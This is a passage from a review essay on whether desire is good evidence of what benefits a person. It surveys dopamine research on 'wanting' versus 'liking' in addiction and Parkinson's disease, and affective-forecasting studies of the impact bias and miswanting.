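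Other findings fit less well. The review *Determinants of Sweetness Preference* describes one study in which patients and healthy people had the same preference for sugar solutions and another in which their preferences differed at high concentrations. *From movement to motivation* reports that patients with greater dopamine loss have more severe anhedonia. Anhedonia originally meant an inability to feel pleasure, but researchers often count loss of interest too, so the correlation may partly reflect reduced wanting.

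Haas, Berg and colleagues (2022), in *Parkinson's Disease and Sugar Intake*, describe studies in which people with Parkinson's reported strong cravings for sweets and ate more fast-acting carbohydrates than healthy people. If losing dopamine simply reduced wanting, these patients should have craved sweets less. Haas and colleagues discuss the possibility that sugar raises dopamine through its effect on insulin, so that patients are medicating themselves without knowing it.

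Medication for Parkinson's disease can cause dramatic cravings. According to Robinson and Berridge, unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop compulsive behaviours. Among those who take dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly, up to 45% may develop strong new urges. Some begin to gamble, shop, binge on food or pursue sex compulsively. Other patients crave L-dopa itself, take far more than their prescribed dose and visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. They do not like the medicine more than other patients do. Patients whose brain scans showed the most dopamine release after taking L-dopa reported the most compulsive wanting for it, but not the most liking.

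These patients are the closest human counterpart to the rats that pressed harder for sugar after amphetamine. A man takes a drug that his neurologist prescribed to help him move, and he finds that he wants to gamble. Gambling has not become any better for him, and if he learns that the drug can cause such urges, he has reason to discount his own as evidence that gambling is good for him.

### Incentive sensitization

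Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that addictive drugs can do something similar to people who start with healthy brains. According to their incentive-sensitization theory, repeated doses with breaks in between make a susceptible person's dopamine system react more and more strongly. This is the opposite of tolerance, and it can last for months or years after the person stops taking the drug. Because dopamine increases the pull of rewards but not the pleasure they give, the person comes to want the drug more without enjoying it more. Learning directs this wanting at the drug, since the places, people and equipment associated with past doses now trigger the reaction. In the formula for the pull of a cue, sensitization is a lasting rise in $\kappa$.

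The oversensitive system reacts in bursts to drug cues and vivid thoughts of the drug, and above all in places where the person expects to get it. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, then begin to crave a cigarette as the landing approaches. Nicotine withdrawal should build up steadily from the last cigarette, so it does not easily explain the late craving.

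Most people who try a drug do not become addicted to it. Robinson and Berridge put the share of people who try heroin and become addicted at 25–40%. Among patients who receive opioids for pain, fewer than 4% develop problematic use. Many people who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop without help by their thirties or forties. Genes, sex, hormones and past stress affect how easily a person becomes sensitized. However, these percentages are rates of addiction, and nobody measured how many of these people were sensitized.

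Under the theory, addicts can still enjoy the drug. In a ten-year study of drinkers that Robinson and Berridge cite, people who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Their desire was still a fair sign that they would enjoy a drink, but the increase in desire did not mean they would enjoy it more.

George Koob and colleagues explain addiction differently, as an attempt to escape withdrawal and other distress. If they are right, an addict's desire is better evidence of benefit than it seems, because the drug does bring relief. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs for this reason, but object that withdrawal from cocaine is often mild and brief, and that people relapse months after withdrawal has ended, sometimes when they are happy. They also reject the view that addiction is mainly habit,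 because an addict who has to find money and a dealer every day must keep solving new problems, which habits cannot do.

### Pursuit without awareness

The psychologist Marian Fischman let experienced cocaine users choose between two intravenous injections by tapping one of two plates. When one injection was salt water and the other a very small dose of cocaine, they reliably chose the cocaine, even when each injection required 200 taps. Neither their heart rates nor their answers to mood questionnaires showed any effect of the drug. They told Fischman that both options were placebo and that they had been sampling them equally.

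Later work in the same laboratory found that users' choices could also conflict with what they said the drug was worth. One man chose a high dose of cocaine over a low dose plus ten dollars three times out of four. When the researchers asked what he would pay for the high dose, he said he would not buy cocaine of such low quality.

*The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts* (1991) reports a similar experiment with five former heroin users, who had to press a lever 3,000 times for one injection. They did not keep pressing for placebo, but four of the five did for 3.75 milligrams of morphine. According to Robinson and Berridge, the volunteers worked for a very low dose even though they said it was placebo and had no effect on them.

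Robinson and Berridge interpret these cases as wanting without conscious desire or pleasure. But the questionnaires may have missed a faint sensation that the users noticed, a possibility that Fischman's laboratory raised about a different cocaine experiment. Alternatively, the users may have learned to repeat whatever action the drug followed, without being especially drawn to the drug or its cues. On either explanation, the users' choices are still poor evidence of what they thought the injections were worth.

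Ordinary adults can also want something more strongly for reasons they don't notice. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, showed people happy or angry faces too briefly to see consciously, then offered them a drink. Thirsty participants poured and drank more after happy faces than after angry ones. In a second experiment, happy faces made thirsty people willing to pay more for the drink. The faces did not change people's reported mood.

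Winkielman and colleagues think the faces set off a positive or negative emotional reaction that people were unaware of, and that this reaction affected how much they wanted the drink. The reaction could count as unconscious liking, so this experiment does not separate wanting from liking. But people were reacting to a face, and the drink was the same whichever face they saw, so the extra wanting carried no information about the drink.

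### Evidence that dopamine affects pleasure

Some human studies suggest that dopamine influences how much people enjoy things. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (2019), Laura Ferreri and colleagues played people music in separate sessions after giving them L-dopa, the dopamine blocker risperidone or a placebo. L-dopa increased both enjoyment and motivation to hear the music, while risperidone reduced both. Defenders of the split between wanting and liking could reply that much of the pleasure of music lies in anticipating what comes next, whereas a sip of milkshake requires little anticipation. The McGill researchers had already suggested that dopamine might affect mood through anticipation. This reply is plausible, but it narrows the theory, since many everyday pleasures also involve anticipation.

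In *Amphetamine-induced dopamine release in human ventral striatum correlates with euphoria*, Drevets, Gautier and colleagues scanned people's brains and found that those who released more dopamine in response to amphetamine felt more euphoric. This correlation doesn't show that dopamine caused the euphoria, because amphetamine also affects other chemical messengers that could raise mood.

A small trial at Oxford is harder to dismiss, because it used the depletion method. Fifteen volunteers took 20 milligrams of amphetamine, about what a man of average weight received at McGill, and those who had drunk the depleting mixture reported weaker stimulant effects. Another depletion trial may explain the difference, because depletion reduced methamphetamine's "buzz" and racing thoughts but not the lift in mood. If that explanation is right, dopamine contributes to feeling stimulated, which people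 may or may not enjoy.

Dopamine drugs differ in their effects. Haney, Collins and colleagues found that a drug that activates one type of dopamine receptor, D1, made cocaine less enjoyable to users but did not change how often they chose it. They also describe an earlier experiment in which pergolide, which mainly activates another type, D2, increased users' craving for cocaine. *Enhanced Taste Recognition Following Subacute Treatment With The Dopamine D2/D3 Receptor Agonist* reports a trial with 40 healthy volunteers in which about two weeks on the Parkinson's drug pramipexole seemed to dull reactions to sweet and bitter tastes. The effect disappeared once the researchers adjusted for nausea, a side effect.

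Together, these studies cast doubt on the claim that dopamine has no part in human pleasure. They cast less doubt on the claim that wanting and liking can change separately, which is the one that matters for treating desire as evidence of what is good for you. In the D1 experiment, for example, users chose cocaine just as often after it had become less enjoyable.

### What questionnaires measure

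Outside drug trials, most people can only tell researchers what they want and like by answering questions. It is unclear whether their answers measure what Berridge means by "wanting" and "liking". A woman asked how much she wants a piece of chocolate may imagine eating it and report how good she expects it to taste. She may do the same when asked how much she likes chocolate. Her two answers will then agree even if her brain processes wanting and liking separately.

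In 2016, Eva Pool and colleagues reviewed 84 publications on wanting and liking in humans and found no agreed way to measure the two. Remco Havermans had made a similar complaint about food research in 2011. Robinson and Berridge doubt that people can always tell wanting from liking, and think someone who no longer wants a thing may conclude that they no longer like it. This explains why questionnaires might miss the difference, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because matching answers could always be attributed to poor introspection instead of counting as evidence against it.

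File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"*, used the need for willpower as a measure of wanting. In an online survey, 749 people said which of four kinds of substance and ten activities, from alcohol to shopping and social media, they had overdone in the past year. They imagined having each of those in front of them, then rated how good they would feel and how much willpower they would need to resist. People who used a substance or did an activity more often, more intensively or with more severe problems said they would need more willpower, but they did not expect to feel any better.

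The ratings of expected feeling measure predicted utility rather than liking, because nobody drank or bought anything. The survey is therefore more relevant to irrational miswanting than to the split between wanting and liking. Needing more willpower could also reflect weak self-control or a long habit. The survey covered only things that people already thought they overdid, and for their main statistical model File and colleagues chose the item on each person's list with the largest gap between wanting and liking. The results are therefore weak evidence of how common such gaps are. File and colleagues also mention an earlier questionnaire study by Willner and colleagues, in which heavier drinkers and more dependent amphetamine users scored higher on both wanting and liking.

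People's reports of wanting and liking do sometimes change separately. In *Ketogenic diet reduces a neurobiological craving signature in inpatients*, people in hospital for alcohol use disorder ate either a very low-carbohydrate diet or a standard one for three weeks. Those on the low-carbohydrate diet came to want alcohol less when they saw cues for it, but their ratings of how pleasant the cues were did not change. However, how pleasant someone finds a picture of a drink is a poor measure of how much they enjoy drinking it.

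### Desires outside addiction

When healthy people have tried something several times, their choices often match how it made them feel. Researchers at the University of Chicago gave volunteers with no history of drug problems two capsules of different colours, one with a small dose of amphetamine and one with a placebo. They tried each capsule twice on separate days, then chose one on each of five further days. Amphetamine had made the 20 people who chose it every time more elated and friendly, but it had made the 11 who always chose placebo more depressed and anxious. The researchers left people with mixed choices out of this comparison, which probably made the match look closer than it is, but the choices of the people they compared were still good evidence of which capsule made them feel better.

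Rolls considers this the normal case and notes in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that departures from it often involve artificial interference with dopamine or conditions such as addiction. The human evidence largely fits his view, since the most striking gaps appeared in cocaine users, former heroin users and patients on dopamine medication.

However, the same brain systems operate in everyone. *Dopamine and food reward* (2012), which used the depletion method to study appetite, provides evidence that dopamine helps motivate people to eat ordinary food. Robinson and Berridge suggest that anyone who is starving might feel something like an addict's compulsion, although a starving person also needs the food. The participants who poured more after unseen smiles were also ordinary adults.

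For most everyday desires, the human studies give little reason to doubt that people will enjoy what they want, especially if they have had it before. They give more reason to doubt that a stronger desire predicts more enjoyment, or that a sudden increase in desire means the thing has become better. For example, the thirsty participants would probably have enjoyed a drink whichever face they saw, but the face affected how much they poured.

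## Experiments that compare predicted with felt emotion

People often want a holiday, a promotion or an hour online because they expect to enjoy it, and such a desire is no better evidence of what is good for them than the expectation behind it. Psychologists call a prediction of one's own future feelings an affective forecast. To test these forecasts, they ask one group, the forecasters, to predict how they would feel at some point after an event. Another group, the experiencers, go through the event and report how they feel at that point. If the forecasters predict an average happiness of 3 on a seven-point scale and the experiencers report an average of 5, the forecasts were two points too low. In some studies the same people do both, so the gap can't be due to differences between two groups.

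*Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) describes people as adept at predicting whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant. People make more mistakes about how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last. They usually overestimate both, an error psychologists call the impact bias. Knowing whether something will be pleasant is enough to choose between a soft drink and a root canal, but a woman choosing between her phone and a novel expects to enjoy both, so she has to predict how much she will enjoy each.

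### Break-ups, tenure and an election

In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) compared forecasts with experience for three kinds of event outside the laboratory. They asked 194 students who had never been through the break-up of a close relationship how happy they would be two months after one, and compared the answers with the reported happiness of 36 students whose relationships had ended within the past two months. They also asked 334 single students how happy they would be six months into a relationship, and compared the answers with the reported happiness of 57 students who had been in one for six months or less.

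In the tenure study, 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas predicted how happy they would be in the years after learning whether they had won tenure, a permanent post. The study also included former assistant professors who had learned the outcome in the previous five years, of whom 25 had got tenure and seven had not. The election study covered the 1994 race for governor of Texas, in which George W. Bush beat Ann Richards. The researchers questioned voters as they left a polling station and reached 25 of them by telephone about a month later. All the ratings below are averages on a scale from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy).

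| Event | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Break-up, two months on | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| New relationship, six months on | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| Failing to get tenure, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Getting tenure, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Own candidate loses, one month on | 4.07 | 5.33 |
| Own candidate wins, one month on | 4.90 | 4.40 |

The students who had never had a break-up rated their current happiness at 5.27 and expected a break-up to leave them much less happy, but students who had recently had one were just as happy as those who had not. Forecasts of good events were much more accurate. When Gilbert and colleagues pooled the three studies, they found that people clearly overestimated the effect of bad events (an effect size of about 0.4, on the same scale as a correlation) and barely overestimated the effect of good ones (between 0.02 and 0.12).

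The break-up and tenure studies compared different people, so differences between the groups could explain their results. Students who had never had a break-up may have been the ones who would take it hardest, and some of those who had been through one had presumably ended the relationship themselves. Seven professors is also a very small group. The election study avoided the first problem by following the same voters before and after, but it was small too. A later study of student housing is more convincing because students were assigned to dormitories at random. Wilson and Gilbert report that students expected living in a desirable or undesirable dormitory to make a large difference to their happiness a year later, but by then the students in both kinds were almost equally happy.

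Errors in predicting how bad events will feel can also strengthen desires for good ones. How much a professor wants tenure presumably depends on how much better she expects life to be with it than without it. The forecasters expected a difference of 2.48 points in the first five years, but among professors who had been through the decision, those granted tenure and those denied it differed by only 0.53. About two-thirds of the exaggeration came from overly gloomy forecasts of failure, and the rest from overly rosy forecasts of success.

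### Failing to foresee one's own coping

Gilbert and colleagues attribute part of the gloom in these forecasts to the psychological immune system, their name for the ways people excuse, rationalise and reinterpret bad news until it hurts less. People mostly do this without noticing, so they leave it out of their forecasts, a mistake the researchers call immune neglect. Richards's supporters seem to have made this mistake. Before the election they rated Bush's promise as a governor at 2.93 out of 7, and they expected to think the same a month after a Bush victory. A month after he won they rated him at 3.60, although he had not yet taken office.

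A laboratory experiment tested this explanation more carefully. The researchers told 91 women that they could earn $25 for trying out products if business students decided to hire them after listening to their answers to some questions. For half of the women, one student would decide, using questions that had little to do with the job. For the others, three students would decide, using questions whose relevance the researchers explained, and they could reject a woman only if all three independently found her unfit. Every woman then got a rejection letter.

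Some of the women had predicted their feelings beforehand. They expected to drop by about two points on a ten-point scale of happiness, whoever made the decision, and to feel much the same ten minutes later. They actually dropped by less than a point at first. After ten minutes, the women whom the panel had rejected were 1.26 points below their starting level, while those whom one student had rejected were back at theirs. The women had not foreseen how much it would help that they could easily dismiss the opinion of one person who asked silly questions. They knew what the event would be and little else happened in those ten minutes, so a vague picture of the event or later distractions probably do not explain their error. The evidence is not overwhelming, because a statistical test of the whole pattern was not significant ($p = 0.18$) and the conclusion rests on narrower comparisons that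 the researchers had planned.

They got a similar result when they gave students unflattering personality profiles. Among students who thought well of themselves, those who believed a computer had written the profile were happier five minutes later than those who believed two experienced clinicians had written it (5.31 against 3.80 out of 7). Forecasters did not predict this difference. Some of these groups had only five people.

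In both experiments the researchers inferred coping from the circumstances. Hoerger (2012) measured it more directly in *Coping strategies and immune neglect in affective forecasting*. In mid-January, 325 students predicted how they would feel on the evening of Valentine's Day. On the day, they reported their feelings and described what they had done. Eight raters with clinical training then scored the descriptions for helpful coping, such as making plans with friends, and unhelpful coping, such as brooding. Students who coped better felt better, but coping had little or no relation to what they had predicted. The 237 students without a date predicted an average of 5.26 on a nine-point scale and reported an average of 6.34.

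The 88 students with a date made the opposite error, expecting to feel better (8.24) than they did (7.70). The worse they coped, the further their feelings tended to fall short of their forecasts. A date can bring arguments and disappointments that people have to cope with, so immune neglect may distort forecasts of good events too, although Gilbert and colleagues had expected it to distort only forecasts of bad ones. The coping scores could partly reflect mood, because a student in a low mood might describe the same evening more bleakly. Hoerger replies that if the scores simply reflected feelings, they should have correlated strongly with the students' forecasts, as actual feelings did, but they did not.

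### What makes good things look better in advance

The forecasting errors that matter most for desire are those that make good events look better than they will be. One is focalism, the tendency to think about an event in isolation and forget how much else will be going on. A football fan who imagines his team winning an important game leaves out the deadline at work and the car that needs fixing. In 2000, Timothy Wilson and colleagues found that college football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. Students who first filled in a diary of the time they would spend on classes, meals and friends in the days after a game made more moderate forecasts, but they still overestimated the game's effect.

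People also fail to foresee how quickly they will get used to good news. Wilson and Gilbert think people get used to surprising events by explaining them to themselves. A student who unexpectedly gets an A is overjoyed, but once she works out why it happened, the grade starts to seem normal and gives her less pleasure. If that is right, a pleasant event should please people for longer when they can't explain it. To test this, experimenters gave students in a library a card with a dollar coin attached. Five minutes later, the students were in a better mood if the card's text made the gift hard to explain. Other students, asked to predict their mood, thought they would be happier with the card that made the gift easy to explain.

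People also make the error of projecting their present state onto the future. Wilson and Gilbert cite evidence that shoppers who are full underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week, and that heroin users who have just injected underestimate how much they will crave the drug when they have gone without it. These are predictions of wanting, but the same error could affect predictions of liking. A hungry shopper should likewise overestimate how much she will enjoy the food she is buying for next week, because she assumes she will be just as hungry when she eats it.

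Gilbert and colleagues list several other causes. People may picture the wrong event, like the future dog owner in Wilson and Gilbert's example who imagines a faithful companion and gets a dog that chews shoes. They may hold mistaken beliefs, such as that getting rich brings permanent happiness. They may start from how they would feel at first and adjust too little for the passage of time. They may also exaggerate because it is pleasant to imagine a wonderful wedding or holiday.

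Of these causes, focalism, adjusting too little for time and failing to foresee one's own adaptation most clearly inflate forecasts of good events. Immune neglect does so only when a good event brings troubles of its own. Projection can raise or lower a forecast. It raises the forecast when a person is already in the state that makes a thing attractive, and people often choose in that state, for example when they shop for food because they are hungry.

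People underestimate some pleasures as well. *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019) mentions a study in which people underestimated how much they would enjoy talking to a stranger because they had not considered that they would try to make a good impression. People can also underestimate their reaction to something when they imagine it without a vivid detail, such as the smell of cookies baking. In cases like these, a weak desire would be misleading evidence that a thing is not worth having.

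### Why experience does not reliably correct forecasts

Under the right conditions, people can correct these errors after a few wrong predictions. People with claustrophobia overestimate how frightened they will be in a small enclosed space. When researchers had them state a prediction and then go in, their predictions became more accurate within a few trials. Gilbert and colleagues point out that everyday life rarely offers such clear feedback. Few people predict exactly how happy a new car will make them, so they have no exact prediction to compare with the result. Even if they did make one, they might misremember it.

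People who notice a forecasting error tend to draw too narrow a lesson from it. Someone who found a roller coaster less frightening than she expected may conclude that it was lower than it looked, not that she copes with frightening things better than she thinks. Wilson and Gilbert add that people sometimes credit an outside power with a recovery they brought about themselves. An employee who is surprisingly happy after a transfer to an unattractive town may thank God for it, and will then dread the next transfer just as much.

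Experience should correct forecasts of good events more easily than forecasts of bad ones, because people seek out what they expect to enjoy and find out whether they were right. Someone who avoids snails because she expects them to be disgusting never learns that she would have liked them. Gilbert and colleagues suggest this as one reason they found so little exaggeration in forecasts of good events. It is also some reason to trust desires for familiar things, such as a favourite meal, more than desires for things a person has never tried.

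Poor memory for feelings may be a smaller obstacle than poor memory for forecasts. Two days after Valentine's Day, Hoerger's students recalled very accurately how they had felt that evening. Their recollections correlated at 0.91 with their reports at the time, compared with 0.56 for their recollections of their forecasts. Yet these students were about 20 years old and had presumably lived through many earlier Valentine's Days, and both groups still made large errors in predicting how they would feel on this one. Recalling a single evening after two days is also easier than recalling the previous year's, or summing up a mixed experience such as the woman's hour of scrolling.

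### Whether people misread the forecasting question

In the three field studies, forecasters imagined an event and then predicted how happy they would be "in general". Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* that this procedure makes people look worse at forecasting than they are. A voter who has just imagined her candidate losing may take the question to mean how she will feel when she thinks about the loss. After the election, the researcher asks how happy she is in general without mentioning the election, so she answers about her life as a whole. Her forecast then looks too extreme, even if she correctly predicted how she would feel when thinking about the loss.

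Levine and colleagues tested this with 394 students who supported either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 presidential election. Asked how happy they would be on a nine-point scale if Obama won, his supporters predicted about 7.5 on average and McCain's predicted about 3. These averages were nearly the same whether the question was about their feelings in general or their feelings about the result. In the days after Obama's victory, students in both camps who reported how happy they were in general had overestimated the effect of the result. But among students who reported how they felt about his victory, McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had predicted.

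In a follow-up survey, Levine and colleagues asked people how they had understood the general question. Between 75% and 81%, depending on how the researchers phrased the options, said they thought it was about their feelings towards the election result. These people also predicted stronger feelings than those who had understood the question as the researchers meant it.

Another experiment tried to prevent the misreading. Students predicted how they would feel in the week after getting an exam grade. Half answered only the usual general question. The rest first answered two others, about how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, to make clear that the general question was about something different. Most students then did worse than they had expected. Among them, those given the usual procedure had predicted a happiness of 4.42 out of 9 and reported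 6.36, while those given the extra questions had predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03. The extra questions reduced the error by about two-thirds, which suggests that misreading caused much of it but not all.

The extra questions seem to have helped less for students who did better than they had expected. These students overestimated their happiness by about 1.7 points with the usual procedure and about 1.3 with the extra questions. The 1.3-point gap was not statistically significant, but the groups had only 11 and 9 students, so the result is weak evidence either way about forecasts of good events.

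Levine and colleagues also combined 84 published studies with 9,870 participants. They grouped the studies by whether the question about actual feelings mentioned the event, and whether it was asked immediately or after a delay. The table gives the average overestimate in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

| Question about actual feelings | Asked immediately | Asked after a delay |
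|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Feelings about the event | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Only the 0.80 differed significantly from zero. Levine and colleagues concluded that people predict fairly accurately how strongly they will feel while they are thinking about an event. But the 0.37 came from only seven studies, too few to show that the true figure is close to zero.

### Wilson and Gilbert's answer and the reply

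Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, rejected this conclusion. They objected that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradicted them, classified studies badly and recorded some results wrongly, and that the averages included experimental conditions designed to reduce the bias. Leaving those conditions out raised the 0.37 to 0.53, and also recoding several studies raised the −0.01 to 0.50. They thought focalism could also explain the new experiments. People who expect an event to dominate their lives might therefore read a general question as being about the event, and the extra questions about the exam might have made students think more broadly.

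Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, replied that their opponents had recoded selected studies without applying the same rules to all of them. With most of the proposed changes made, the overestimate was still larger for general questions after a delay than for the other kinds of question. They also reported that voters who considered the election more important were no more likely to misread the question. Students who got the extra questions about their exam expected to think about their grade as much as the other students did, which counts against the idea that the questions had broadened their attention.

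The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a delay. In one of the 1998 experiments, women read a newspaper story about a baby who had suffocated in a playpen, answered two questions about how well written and how absorbing it was, and then reported their feelings. They were much less upset than forecasters had predicted. Levine and colleagues classified this as a delayed report. Wilson and Gilbert found that absurd because, they argued, the women must still have been thinking about the story.

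Levine and colleagues tested this point with a new experiment. They had 94 people read a summary of an article about a child's death and predict how bad they would feel after reading it in full. Three other groups, of about 90 people each, read the full article and reported their feelings at different moments. The scale had nine points, with higher numbers meaning worse feelings.

| Group | Average rating |
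|---|---|
| Forecasters | 4.92 |
| Readers, immediately after the article | 4.33 |
| Readers, after the two questions about the writing | 3.41 |
| Readers, after a neutral two-minute video | 2.93 |

The forecasts were significantly too high for the readers who first answered the questions or watched the video, but not for those who reported their feelings immediately. This supports the decision to treat even two questions as a delay. It is weaker support for the claim that people predict immediate feelings accurately, because the forecasters still overestimated those feelings by 0.59 points. That gap was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but would have been borderline without the correction.

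The experiment also shows how quickly a feeling can fade. The forecasts were nearly right for the moment after reading, but about two points too high for the moment after two minutes of an unrelated video. Someone deciding whether to read the article might care only about that first moment, but a person deciding whether to move to another city needs to know how she will feel over months, most of which she will spend thinking about other things.

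### What both sides accept

Levine and colleagues agree with Wilson and Gilbert that people adapt to an event faster, and think about it less often, than they expect. Both sides therefore accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their feelings in general. They disagree about how much of the measured error comes from the question people are asked, and about how well people predict how strongly they will feel when they are thinking about the event.

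Levine and colleagues argue that the moments when people think about an event matter even if they are rare. Years after losing a child, parents may be in much the same general mood as before and still feel extreme distress whenever they think of the child. It would be wrong to tell them that the loss had made little difference, or that they could stop keeping their other children away from traffic. A measure of average happiness can miss part of what makes an event good or bad, so a forecast that exaggerates the effect on average happiness may still be right about something important.

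Before an exam, Lench and colleagues (2019) asked 643 students to predict separately how strongly they would feel about their grade two days after getting it, how often they would have that feeling and how much the grade would affect their overall mood. The students later reported all three. On nine-point scales, they overestimated the strength of the feeling by 0.36 points, the effect on mood by 0.55 and the frequency of the feeling by 1.16. The traditional question about feelings in general produced an error of 2.02 points. Students who overestimated how often they would think about the grade also tended to overestimate how often they would feel something about it, as one would expect from focalism.

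The students still overestimated how strong their feelings would be. The error was small, though with a group this large it was clearly more than chance. A second study, of 706 US citizens around the 2016 presidential election, also found that people predicted the strength of their feelings better than their frequency or the effect on mood. Their overestimate of the effect on mood grew as time passed. If these results hold for other events, people should be better at predicting how much they will enjoy a concert, which holds their attention while it lasts, than how much a new car will add to their lives. They may correctly predict how much pleasure they will get from looking at the car but misjudge how often they will feel it.

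Average errors are also a poor guide to whether people who expect to feel better actually do. Levine and colleagues cite a review by Mathieu and Gosling that found a mean correlation of only 0.28 between predicted and felt emotion across 16 studies. In the Obama study, the correlation reached 0.89 when students reported their feelings about the result, but that figure combined supporters of both candidates, whose forecasts and feelings differed greatly. Among Hoerger's students, the correlation was 0.33 for those with a date and 0.46 for those without. All these figures compare different people facing the same event. A woman choosing between her phone and a novel has to compare how much she would enjoy each, and if she overestimates both by the same amount, she will still pick the one she enjoys more.

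## Whether forecasting errors change what people choose

A person can badly misjudge how much he will enjoy things and still choose well, as long as he ranks the options correctly. Suppose a man can spend his savings on a new car or on regular trips to see old friends, and that over the next few years the car would add 4 points to his happiness and the trips 6. If he overestimates both by 50%, he expects 6 points from the car and 9 from the trips, and he rightly chooses the trips. If he forecasts the trips accurately but pictures the car so vividly that he doubles its value, he expects 8 points from the car and 6 from the trips, and he wrongly chooses the car.

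Call the true values $v_{\text{car}}$ and $v_{\text{trips}}$, and the factors by which he exaggerates them $b_{\text{car}}$ and $b_{\text{trips}}$. He makes the wrong choice only if

$$\frac{b_{\text{car}}}{b_{\text{trips}}} > \frac{v_{\text{trips}}}{v_{\text{car}}} = 1.5.$$

Whether exaggeration changes a choice depends on how much it differs between the options, not on its overall size. A small difference can reverse people's ranking of two nearly equal options, but then they lose little by choosing the worse one.

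In a 2022 report on affective forecasting, the Happier Lives Institute, a charity research group, applies the same reasoning to donors. If people misjudged the effect of every problem on happiness in the same way, correcting them would not change how the problems ranked. The report also describes kidney patients who expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by 25 points out of 100 a year later. It rose by only 15, a large error, but the patients who wanted the transplant were still right to expect it to improve their lives.

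Even a uniform error can mislead someone who has to give up something he values accurately to get an option. Suppose the man can afford the trips only by working overtime that would lower his happiness by 7 points. The trips would raise it by less than that, but he expects them to raise it by 9, so he works the overtime.

### Gilbert and Wilson's account of miswanting

*Miswanting* (Gilbert and Wilson, 2000) defines wanting as a prediction of liking, so a person miswants when the prediction is wrong. This definition excludes cases where a cue makes someone want a thing more than they expect to like it, so it covers only part of what people ordinarily call desire.

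In their account, a want draws on the details a person imagines, his beliefs about his own tastes, and the feeling he has while imagining. Each can be wrong. He may picture the wrong event, as when a future dog owner imagines a faithful companion. He may also misread his feeling, as when he buys expensive circus tickets because he feels excited, without realising that the excitement comes from good news about his uncle's health.

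An experiment by Daniel Read and George Loewenstein shows how a mistaken belief about one's own tastes can change a choice. They asked people to choose in advance a snack for each of three consecutive Mondays. People tended to plan for variety, for instance a Snickers bar on two Mondays and tortilla chips on the third, and were disappointed when they got the snack they liked less. They knew exactly what the snacks were like, but ranked them wrongly because they overlooked that a week is long enough to be ready for another Snickers.

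Thinking harder about a choice does not reliably improve it. Wilson and colleagues let students choose between a reproduction of an Impressionist painting and a poster of a cat with a funny caption. They asked some of the students to think about their reasons before choosing. When the experimenters telephoned later, those students were less satisfied with their posters than the others.

In a grocery store, however, keeping a shopping list stopped temporary hunger from changing what people bought. Gilbert and Wilson describe an experiment in which shoppers wrote down what they had come to buy, and some ate a quarter of a pound of blueberry muffins before going in. Eating muffins reduced unplanned purchases among shoppers who had to hand over their lists, but made no difference among those who kept them. This is direct evidence that hunger changes purchases, although the receipts could not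 show whether anyone regretted the extra ones.

In a third experiment, neither feelings nor beliefs helped students predict how much they would enjoy a bite of spaghetti the next morning or the next evening. Those who were distracted while predicting expected to enjoy it more if they were already hungry. Those who could think about it expected to enjoy it more in the evening, because spaghetti is dinner food. When they ate it, neither their earlier hunger nor the time of day measurably affected their enjoyment.

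Gilbert and Wilson's concern about larger decisions is mostly that people give up too much for what they want. For example, someone may work long hours to keep a job, and so see little of his children, because he greatly overestimates how bad losing it would be. Gilbert and Wilson do not conclude that all desires are misdirected.

### Preferring choices that can be undone

People also pay to keep their options open, for example by shopping where they can return things. Keeping that option could make them less satisfied if they come to terms with an outcome mainly once they are stuck with it. A buyer who can still return a small sports car keeps noticing how cramped it is, while one who can't may come to like the tight fit.

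Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, tested this idea by teaching 64 Harvard students to develop photographs. Each student made two prints and had to give one away. Some could swap the prints during the next few days, though only one asked to, while others knew that their choice was final. One group predicted how strongly they would prefer the print they had kept, and they expected the chance to swap to make no difference. Another group reported their actual preference about three days later, and their liking for the kept print, relative to the other one, had increased more when the choice was final. The difference remained about eight days later, after the chance to swap had passed, but by then it was only borderline significant when measured against their original ratings ($p = 0.06$).

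The comparison of actual preferences was based on 25 students, who had known before choosing whether they could change their minds. Those with a final choice may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert ruled this out in a second experiment, in which 60 students ranked nine art posters and then chose between copies of the two they had ranked third and fourth. Only after choosing did they learn whether they could exchange the poster during the following month. Fifteen minutes later, the students who could not exchange their poster ranked it an average of 0.71 places higher than before, while those who could exchange it ranked it 0.07 places lower. Students who only predicted their later rankings again expected no such difference.

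The researchers then described both versions of the poster experiment to 89 other students and asked which they would rather take part in. About 66% preferred the version that allowed an exchange, in which people had ended up liking their posters less, and 84% thought the average student would prefer it too.

This comes closer than the studies of break-ups and elections to showing that a forecasting error changes a choice. If the students thought they would like the poster equally in both versions, the right to exchange it would have looked like a benefit with no drawback, so they did not need to exaggerate how good either version would be. But these 89 students made a hypothetical choice and did not predict their own satisfaction, so the link between the error and the choice is an inference. They also stood to lose less than one place in a ranking of nine. Gilbert and Ebert accept that keeping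 a decision open is often wise when people know little about what they are choosing, such as a job or a place to live, and that people may enjoy knowing they can change their minds.

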